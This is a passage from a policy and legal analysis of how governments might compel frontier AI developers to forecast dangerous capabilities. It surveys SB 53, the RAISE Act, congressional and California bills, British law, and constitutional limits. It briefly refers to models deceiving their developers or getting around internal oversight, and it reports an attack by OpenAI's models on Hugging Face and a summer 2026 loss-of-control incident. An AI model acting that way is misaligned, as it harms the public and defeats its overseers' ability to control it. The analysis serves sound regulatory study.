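The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the group sought the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the program. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had withheld key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

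In its letter of October 30, the government lists 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withholds all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list. One record is the framework, which is seven pages long. Another is a seven-page draft executive order from May, the only record the government cites on legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies about which partners may have early access. None of the descriptions mentions forecasts, but a framework of that length could easily contain a question about future models.

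Anthropic publicly promised early access to its models and their safeguards, rapid warnings about serious misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. It didn't promise to estimate when future models would reach a given capability. OpenAI may have come closer when it described its "plans", but the word could have meant only the launch schedule for GPT-5.6.

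In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expected that companies in the program might face more detailed questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Officials could use the answers to make their own forecasts.

### The case for and against these powers

The case for using these powers is strongest when a dangerous model already exists. The Commerce Department got two models taken offline within hours, but its first survey of AI developers under the Defense Production Act took almost three months to go out. Congress would have taken even longer, and its bills to replace the voluntary framework are still pending. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model for national security reasons.

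Speed matters less when the government wants forecasts. Forecasts are meant to give officials months of notice, so officials can usually spend a few weeks writing a clear question and consulting the companies. But if there were a sudden warning sign, such as a half-trained model scoring far above expectations, officials might want a new estimate within days. ECRA would help them get it only if the company needed a license.

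The weak procedure is a serious objection. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic reported that day that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. Just Security notes that some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with the company. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether this is true. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to create a transparent process for using it.

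There are good reasons to keep some of the material secret. Publishing a list of the NSA's hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass them, and might also help attackers. These reasons are weaker for hiding the legal authority or the kinds of information that companies have to provide. If the framework includes forecasts, nobody outside the government and the companies can check their accuracy.

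Using the same powers to collect forecasts and to restrict models would also discourage honest answers. Suppose the pathogen developer believed in January that its August model had a 50% chance of helping novices. If it expected that saying so would bring a letter like Anthropic's, it would have a reason to report 20% instead. A promise not to restrict a model based on a forecast alone might reduce this problem, but a company would have little reason to trust it while the rules remained secret.

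## State laws and bills in the United States and Britain

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act, IEEPA and ECRA for other purposes, so a president who used them to demand forecasts would first have to show that they apply. A legislature could avoid that question by passing a statute that explicitly requires forecasts. No American state has passed one, nor has Congress or the British Parliament. Their laws and bills on frontier AI mostly require plans, test results and incident reports.

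### California and New York

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, convened experts to design a replacement, and signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) reports that late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of their internal use of models confidential.

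New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one, much closer to California's law, on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Safety framework, published and reviewed every year | The same |
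| Test results | Summary of risk assessments, published by the time a new model is released | The same |
| Risk from internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state accepts |
| Incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
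| Recipient of confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Capability forecast | Not required | Not required |

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All frontier developers must report incidents. Only "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must provide the framework and the internal-use summaries, and only they can be fined.

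The quarterly summary looks most like a forecast, because both laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of future harm. But it covers harm from models the company is already using, so the company doesn't have to estimate what its next model will be able to do. The state also receives summaries only of assessments the company has made.

Even if the pathogen developer were large enough for these laws to cover it, it would not have to tell anyone about its January forecast. After August, its summaries would cover risks such as the new model getting around oversight inside the company. The company could reasonably decide that its own staff will not build a weapon, and so leave out the September trial with novices. Officials might then first read about the trial in November, in the report the company publishes when the model goes on sale.

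California could still use SB 53 to hold a company to a promise to forecast, because the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. If that framework commits the developer to estimate when its models will reach the next threshold, as signatories of the European code have agreed to do, the state could treat a missing estimate as a violation. OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both Californian and European law. But the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to keep forecasting commitments out of the documents they publish in California.

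Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A forecasting statute could copy this rule almost word for word. It would then protect honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but not forecasts that contradict a company's internal estimate.

The two laws have different rules on sharing reports, which would matter if either state added forecasts. New York's office may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows its officials to send the federal government incident reports and reports from employees, but doesn't list the summaries. A state can do little by itself to prepare the country for a dangerous pathogen, so a forecasting duty would need clear permission to share the forecasts.

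New York's office also has a general power to write rules, which the law firm Davis Polk counts among the notable differences between the two laws. California's agency has express power to write rules only to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of its own. New York might therefore be able to add a question about future capabilities without a new statute, though a company could argue that the legislature meant to require only the reports it listed.

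Illinois has since adopted a similar framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI by making companies implement and publish safety frameworks. If that is right, new state laws will probably require plans too.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California chose to collect evidence first. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and officials check the companies' claims.

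Forecasts would suit this approach well, because officials facing that choice need to know how much time they have. SB 53 instead produces evidence about existing models and past harm. The legislature's findings describe incident reports as a way to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge".

Many decisions about the law remain open, according to the Carnegie report, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report also recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One member of the report's writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, so the report draws on people close to both the regulators and the companies they regulate.

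One weakness of SB 53's incident rules is that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model's deception of its developer also counts if it greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe. In a summary of the proposed *ASSURE Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan writes that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold, including an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. Much of what the public knows about such incidents therefore comes from voluntary disclosures by companies.

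A forecasting duty could fail in the same way if it borrowed SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because a company would have to predict an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The company could honestly say it expected no such event, and officials would learn nothing about what its models could do. A model would reach a capability threshold before any such harm occurred, and the threshold can be tested for without anyone getting hurt.

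By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine who the law covers. The department must consider whether a company can tell, before training starts, that the law will apply to it. A forecasting duty would depend on this, because a company would have to know it was covered in time to file a forecast.

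### The three main bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. In Hashim and colleagues' comparison, none of them includes a duty to forecast.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July (Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. It is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would rely on independent organizations to test the models.

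Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on independent testers, but it would require a company to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials could use that requirement to ask for forecasts, as with an export license, though the answers might come too late for that model and help only with the next one.

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to requiring forecasts. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

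A bound of this kind differs from a forecast. Suppose a company agrees that its models' time horizon will not double more often than every four months. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon could then reach at most 128 hours after a year. The company might privately expect 60 hours, but officials would learn only the bound. They would need a forecast to judge whether the bound would slow the company at all. The company would need one too, because it can't promise to stay within the bound without some idea of how capable its next model will be.

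Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. If they are right, the limits would start after AI already had the capability for which they are most needed.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That same week, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a Senate vote on the kill switch bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley or Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

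### Narrower reporting bills

Other bills would require companies to send or publish information without creating a full system of regulation. Two are before Congress and two before the California legislature:

| Bill | Companies covered | What they would report | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models that the Commerce Department selects | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | Seven days after discovery |
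| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more | Security practices, access to model weights, thefts and sabotage, and worrying behavior by models | 72 hours for national security incidents; seven days for serious flaws and worrying behavior |
| California AB 1 | Frontier developers, with the strongest rules for those spending over $100 million a year on frontier research | Incidents, including the kind of loss of control seen in summer 2026 | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
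| California SB 27 | Developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months | What their models can do, staff surveys and how they divide their computing power | Every month |

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The bill also covers dangerous capabilities, so the pathogen developer might have to report the result of its September trial within a week. That would give officials about two months before the launch, but the deadline starts only when the developer finds the capability.

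The Pentagon bill, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would use the government's power as a customer to require reporting from contractors. Vincent (2026) explains in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the defense secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules. Contractors would then have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete. They could easily report capability forecasts on the same schedule.

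A buyer can also ask for information more freely than a regulator can, because companies may refuse the contract. But because they can refuse, contracts would be a poor basis for a general duty. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced in May, so a forecasting condition in such contracts could miss a leading developer.

In September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed disclosure requirements that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC mainly polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, so it would be well placed to punish a company whose forecast contradicted its internal estimate. But it has no special knowledge of biology or cyberattacks, and would need help from other agencies to judge whether a forecast was reasonable.

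Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill to lawmakers, and *Politico* published it on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. According to The Next Web, the government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Forecasts would help little in such a case, because a 50% chance of a dangerous capability eight months from now is not an imminent catastrophe.

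### California's new bills

On December 7, the first day of California's new session, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27. California's attorney general is co-sponsoring both. Lawmakers will start work on them in earnest on January 4, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. Besides reporting incidents faster, companies would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. For the pathogen developer, that would move the assessment from November to August. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers, where they might see internal forecasts that the law doesn't require anyone to file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations and treat AI that improves itself as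 a catastrophic risk.

SB 27 would give officials better material for forecasting than any other American bill. It would require monthly "frontier visibility reports". According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), these would cover the capabilities of frontier models, the allocation of computing power, and surveys of employees on topics including how much AI speeds up their work. The bill's main purpose is to slow AI development, by capping the share of computing power that a company spends on frontier research and by making it wait before it uses a new model for that research.

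Officials could make rough forecasts from these reports by extending trends, such as a company's laboratory score rising from 58% to 62% and then 66% over three monthly reports. They would miss the effect of a large new training run, since the reports would describe models that already exist. A report limited to finished frontier models might also leave out scores from small trial versions, which were the pathogen developer's best evidence about August.

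The legislature could close this gap by also asking when the company expects to cross its next threshold. It could add the same question to the employee survey. A company would then collect forecasts from many people with inside knowledge at almost no extra cost, and executives would find it harder to submit a date their own researchers did not believe. Employees might answer less frankly if their company published the results, so the state would need to keep individual answers confidential.

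The penalties are much higher than SB 53's. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. The bill leaves the percentage blank, but a report 30 days late could cost a company $30 million or more.

Lifland and colleagues point out that independent verification of the monthly reports would begin only on October 1, 2028, 18 months after the computing cap, although Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes the reports as independently verified. Until that date, the regulator could not audit them. The bill also lets each company choose how to measure its computing power, which would make the figures hard to compare.

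Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, so their criticisms of it are more persuasive than their praise. They think the visibility reports account for only a small part of the bill's likely effect. That may be true of its effect on slowing AI development, but the reports could be the most useful part for a government that wants early warning.

The bill's cap would start on April 1, 2027, but California statutes normally take effect the January after they are enacted, and an earlier start requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. The legislature could pass the reporting requirement more easily if it separated it from the cap, since a company has much less to lose from a monthly report than from a limit on its research.

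### Whether federal law would override state law

Congress can override state laws, and a federal statute prevails wherever the two conflict. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. No federal statute currently overrides the state laws on frontier AI, so a state could add a forecasting duty, subject to constitutional limits such as the First Amendment.

Preemption has been the most disputed part of the federal bills. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would override, for three years, state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but nobody has formally introduced it. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the draft would leave in place laws of general applicability and rules that apply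 after a model's release, but could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

A forecasting duty would be especially exposed to such a clause because it is neither a general law nor a rule about released products. It applies only to AI developers and concerns models that don't exist yet.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Because a capability forecast is arguably a risk disclosure, California could probably have kept SB 53 but not added forecasts to it.

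Opinion has since moved toward preserving state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state law so broadly. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

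Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national rule. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June draft and the state laws already define the same terms differently. For example, the state laws count only harm from a "single incident" as catastrophic, while the draft has no such limit. If three states each required a forecast of a slightly different event, a company would have to prepare three estimates that officials could not easily compare.

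A common federal form would solve this, but only if it included a forecast. If a federal law overrode state disclosure rules and required only test results, no government in the country could demand a forecast. The state laws let a company follow a designated federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's own, though New York still gets a copy of each report. The same compromise would work for forecasts.

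### Britain

Britain has no statute that lets the government demand forecasts, or even test results, from frontier developers. AISI tests models because companies agree to let it. A House of Commons committee addressed this lack of statutory powers in *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026.

Existing British law is a poor substitute for a reporting requirement. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers demand information about takeovers in sensitive industries, including AI, but it would not normally apply to a company only training a model.

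If the pathogen developer refused to tell AISI about its January estimate, the institute could do little except ask again. It would also have to consider that it might lose access to the company's next model if it insisted. A regulator with legal powers has less of this problem.

In other respects, Britain is well placed to require forecasts. AISI already measures how fast models' cyber abilities are growing, so it could compare the dates in a company's forecasts with the trend it has measured. Google DeepMind would find a British duty hard to ignore because its headquarters are in London. American developers would be harder to reach, though Parliament could apply the duty to any company that offers its models in Britain, as the EU does with the AI Act in its own market.

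### A law that already compels forecasts

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member country must declare certain chemical activities it expects in the coming year. The United States has to get this information from private companies, so Congress passed an implementing statute in 1998. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also surveyed AI developers in 2024, collects the declarations.

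Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in some inks and can also be used to make mustard gas. An American plant that expects to produce, process or consume more than one metric ton of it next year must declare the expected amount by September 3 of this year. If the plant later plans additional activity, it must declare that at least 15 days before starting. After the year ends, it reports the actual amount, so officials can compare it with the forecast. International inspectors can also visit the plant.

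These rules show that Congress can require private companies to report on the future on a fixed schedule, backed by penalties. The rules explicitly require statements about the next year, so there is no need to argue over whether a power to "obtain information" covers them. Britain accepted the same treaty obligation, and its Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gave ministers the power to collect the information.

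The comparison is weaker on what companies have to predict. A plant's managers decide how much thiodiglycol to make. Falling demand or a broken machine may change the amount, but the managers know which chemical the plant will produce. An AI developer chooses its computing power and training data, then has to test the model to find out what it can do. The chemical declaration is therefore a closer precedent for a notice of planned training than for a capability forecast.

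The difference is one of degree, because developers also make choices that change the forecast. A company has as much control over whether to remove virology papers from the training data as a manufacturer has over a plant's production schedule, and removing them would cut the January form's August estimate from 50% to 15%. The remaining 15% is the chance the company can't rule out even with the papers removed.

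Electric utilities provide a closer precedent for forecasting outcomes that nobody controls. Under the Federal Power Act, large American utilities and planning authorities file ten-year forecasts of peak electricity demand. Demand depends on the weather, the economy and millions of customers, and the forecasts are often wrong. Regulators still require them because power plants take years to build. Energy regulators have advantages that AI regulators lack, including decades of past data and an agreed unit, the megawatt.

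A forecasting statute could combine the two approaches. It could require a company to make firm declarations about what it decides, such as the start of training, the planned computing power and the types of data, and to report changes before they happen. It could also require the company to estimate the probability that the model will have a given capability and to provide the evidence behind that estimate. The statute could penalize the company for hiding or falsifying its estimate, but not for being wrong.

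## Constitutional and administrative limits in the United States

Even if Congress clearly authorized officials to demand forecasts, a developer could still challenge the demand under the Constitution. If officials relied on an older law instead, the developer could also argue that the law didn't authorize the demand or that officials had skipped a required step. The strength of these objections depends heavily on who would see the forecast.

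### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws:

| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Factual and uncontroversial disclosures by a business | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
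| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* test and few survive strict scrutiny, so the choice of test often decides the case.

In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees to add that those clients might still owe court costs. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it struck down a California law that required crisis pregnancy centers to post notices, including one about public programs that offered abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient test from *Zauderer* to that notice, partly because abortion is a controversial subject.

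Lower courts disagree about how controversial a compelled disclosure can be. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld a required warning about cell phone radiation in 2019. But courts have struck down required cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that California could still require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

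In the pathogen example, the trial ratio of 1.3 and the test score of 71% are facts, but the 50% chance of a dangerous model by August 31 is a judgment. The subject is also controversial, because researchers disagree about how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. The developer would therefore have a good argument against applying the *Zauderer* test.

The government's best reply is that a company's judgment about its own business can count as factual. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that a court applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule requiring companies to explain why they bought back their own shares. Securities rules also require public companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their results, which involves some prediction.

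### The climate disclosure ruling

The closest precedent for a public capability forecast is a Ninth Circuit ruling of November 9, 2026, on two California climate laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the state may, for now, require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The judges found that the state probably cannot require the risk reports or the reporting of emissions by suppliers and customers.

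The Ninth Circuit majority treated figures on a company's own emissions as facts that help investors, and applied intermediate scrutiny to the requirement to report them. The requirement to report climate risks failed strict scrutiny. Companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority calling this "a speculative and contested policy question".

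| | Own emissions | Climate-risk report | Capability forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns the company's own operations or products | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Requires a prediction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Requires an opinion on a political issue | No | Yes, according to the court | Arguably not |
| Result under the First Amendment | Probably valid | Probably invalid | Untested |

A developer would argue that its forecast is a prediction too. It could also cite the court's reasoning about suppliers' emissions, which companies would often have had to estimate from substitutes such as industry averages. The judges thought such estimates too inaccurate to justify the requirement when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. Capability forecasts rely on substitutes as well, such as test questions about laboratory work in place of the work itself.

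The government could reply that the January form asks about the result of a defined test of the company's own product, and doesn't require the developer to predict what Congress will do or agree that AI is dangerous. Officials can't make an equally good estimate themselves because they lack the company's test results. Preventing a mass-casualty attack is also a stronger reason to compel speech than informing investors.

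The government would still have to show that forecasts help. The Ninth Circuit relied on studies finding that requiring companies to report their emissions cut those emissions by about 7% to 8%. Nobody has comparable evidence that capability forecasts prevent harm, and a developer's lawyers could point to the large errors experts made in forecasting results on the virology test and the laboratory trial.

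The ruling is preliminary and the panel was divided, so the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still change it. The panel also sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the invalid part. A forecasting statute should therefore state that its other duties, such as notices of planned training, remain in force if a court strikes down the forecast requirement.

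### The challenge to California's training data law

No court has ruled on a forecasting duty for AI developers, but xAI sued in December 2025 to challenge a simpler transparency law, California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a general summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal considered the summaries required by the law commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He was inclined to see them as purely factual but still applied intermediate scrutiny, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer*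 outside cases about misleading advertising. He said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides presented more evidence.

xAI has appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports California in the case, argues for a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about products. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not published a ruling by November 28.

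Even if California wins, the result may not protect a forecasting law. A summary of training data helps customers choose among models already on sale, but the January forecast concerns a model that won't be sold until November. A court could decide that the forecast is too loosely connected to a sale to count as commercial speech, and therefore apply strict scrutiny.

The case also shows that a developer may challenge a modest requirement in court. xAI has agreed to the European code's safety chapter, which calls for dated forecasts, yet it sued over a requirement to summarize its data. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI also sued Colorado in April over the state's AI Act.

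### Whether a confidential report is treated differently

Companies file tax returns and thousands of other reports with agencies, and courts rarely treat these filings as a free speech problem. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the report was for the commission rather than the public.

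But confidentiality does not fully protect a reporting requirement from a constitutional challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked another California law that required online businesses to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them. The law kept those reports confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to give opinions about harmful content. A developer could argue that its forecast is also an opinion about harm. The government could answer that a pathogen trial, unlike the children's reports, does not involve judgments about which speech is harmful.

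Confidentiality also weakens one of the government's arguments, because officials can't defend a forecast as information for customers if the public never sees it. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report to a state agency when they raise certain prices by 10% or more in a year. The companies must describe the factors behind the increase, which resembles the evidence and assumptions on the January form. But Oregon normally publishes the reports, and they concern drugs already on sale. One judge dissented in part because he thought explaining a pricing strategy was not commercial speech.

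Confidentiality helps the government most in arguing that a law goes no further than necessary. A confidential report to a few officials is an obvious alternative to a public statement, so a legislature that required publication would have to explain why that was not enough.

Officials can reduce the risk further by asking for forecasts that already exist. The 50% estimate is an opinion, but it is a fact that the developer's staff made it in January. The document recording that estimate would resemble the existing moderation policies in *X Corp.*, and requesting it would follow Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice to ask for facts instead of judgments.

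### Searches and privacy

The Fourth Amendment protects companies against unreasonable searches, including some demands for documents and reports. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had demanded detailed reports from salt producers to check that they were obeying an order about their pricing. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and set a standard that agencies can usually meet:

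| Requirement | Application to a forecast |
|---|---|
| The agency has authority to make the inquiry | Clear under a dedicated statute; disputed under the Defense Production Act |
| The demand is not too indefinite | The January form would pass. "Describe any dangerous capability you foresee" might not |
| The information is reasonably relevant | Easy to show for pathogens and cyberattacks if officials name the decision that the forecast will inform; harder for persuasion |

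*Morton Salt* is useful to the government because the salt companies had to prepare new reports, not just hand over existing records. But those reports described what the companies had already done, so the case doesn't settle whether an agency can demand a prediction.

xAI also argued that AB 2013 was unconstitutionally vague because it did not define terms such as "dataset" and its list of required information was incomplete. Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win this argument, since the law gave developers a detailed list of topics and xAI itself seemed to understand the word "dataset". He left open how the industry uses such terms. On that reasoning, a forecasting form could probably use a word such as "novice" without defining every detail, but an explicit threshold would make a vagueness challenge much harder.

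A company must also have a chance to object before the government punishes it for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotel owners show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the owners could not first ask a neutral official to review the demand. Refusing a request under the Defense Production Act is a crime, so the government should let a developer take its objection to a judge before it prosecutes.

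Companies have weaker privacy rights than people do, and they can't invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, as their employees can. Constitutional objections would therefore be stronger if officials demanded researchers' personal messages as evidence of what they expected a model to do, or questioned them under oath about a forecast that might expose them to prosecution.

### Trade secrets and public records

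The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data to get its pesticides approved, and objected when the agency wanted to use the data in reviewing competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public.

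Whether Monsanto had a takings claim depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From late 1978, the law specified how the EPA might use and disclose companies' data. Monsanto had no takings claim for data it submitted after that, because it knew the terms and chose to seek approval anyway.

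A forecast could easily contain trade secrets. The predicted date reveals when the developer expects to finish a model, and the supporting evidence may show competitors how well a new training method works. If the government collected a forecast under a promise of confidentiality and then published it, the developer would have a strong legal claim against it. The claim would be weaker if a new statute had provided for publication from the start.

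Advance notice may not be enough to defeat a takings claim. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in return for part of the crop. A developer could similarly argue that it should not have to give up its secrets to sell an AI model. In 2002, a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each tobacco brand, even though tobacco is dangerous and the law served public health.

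Recent rulings show that companies have to be specific when they claim trade secrets. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), Judge Bernal accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown its own data was distinctive. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the drug companies' challenge, to the law as a whole, against Oregon's power to publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it, and the dissenting judge agreed on that point. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, and the state had published none of the information. AI developers would probably mark most of a forecast secret too, so an agency that wanted to publish any of it would need staff to judge those claims.

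Courts usually remedy a taking by awarding compensation rather than ordering the government to stop, so trade secret law would be more likely to make publication expensive for the government than to prevent it.

Other federal laws protect confidential forecasts. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals confidential business information without legal authority can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year. Companies can't sue under the act, but *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) allows them to ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

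The Freedom of Information Act gives the public access to federal records but exempts confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by ruling that companies do not have to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. A developer that had published an estimate could not use the exemption for that figure, but might be able to use it for the evidence behind the estimate. Congress could remove any remaining doubt by explicitly exempting capability forecasts from disclosure.

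### The limits of old statutes

If officials used the Defense Production Act to require capability forecasts, a developer's best argument would be that Congress never authorized this use. The major questions doctrine would strengthen that argument. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court decided that the EPA could not rely on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorized the agency to make a decision of that importance.

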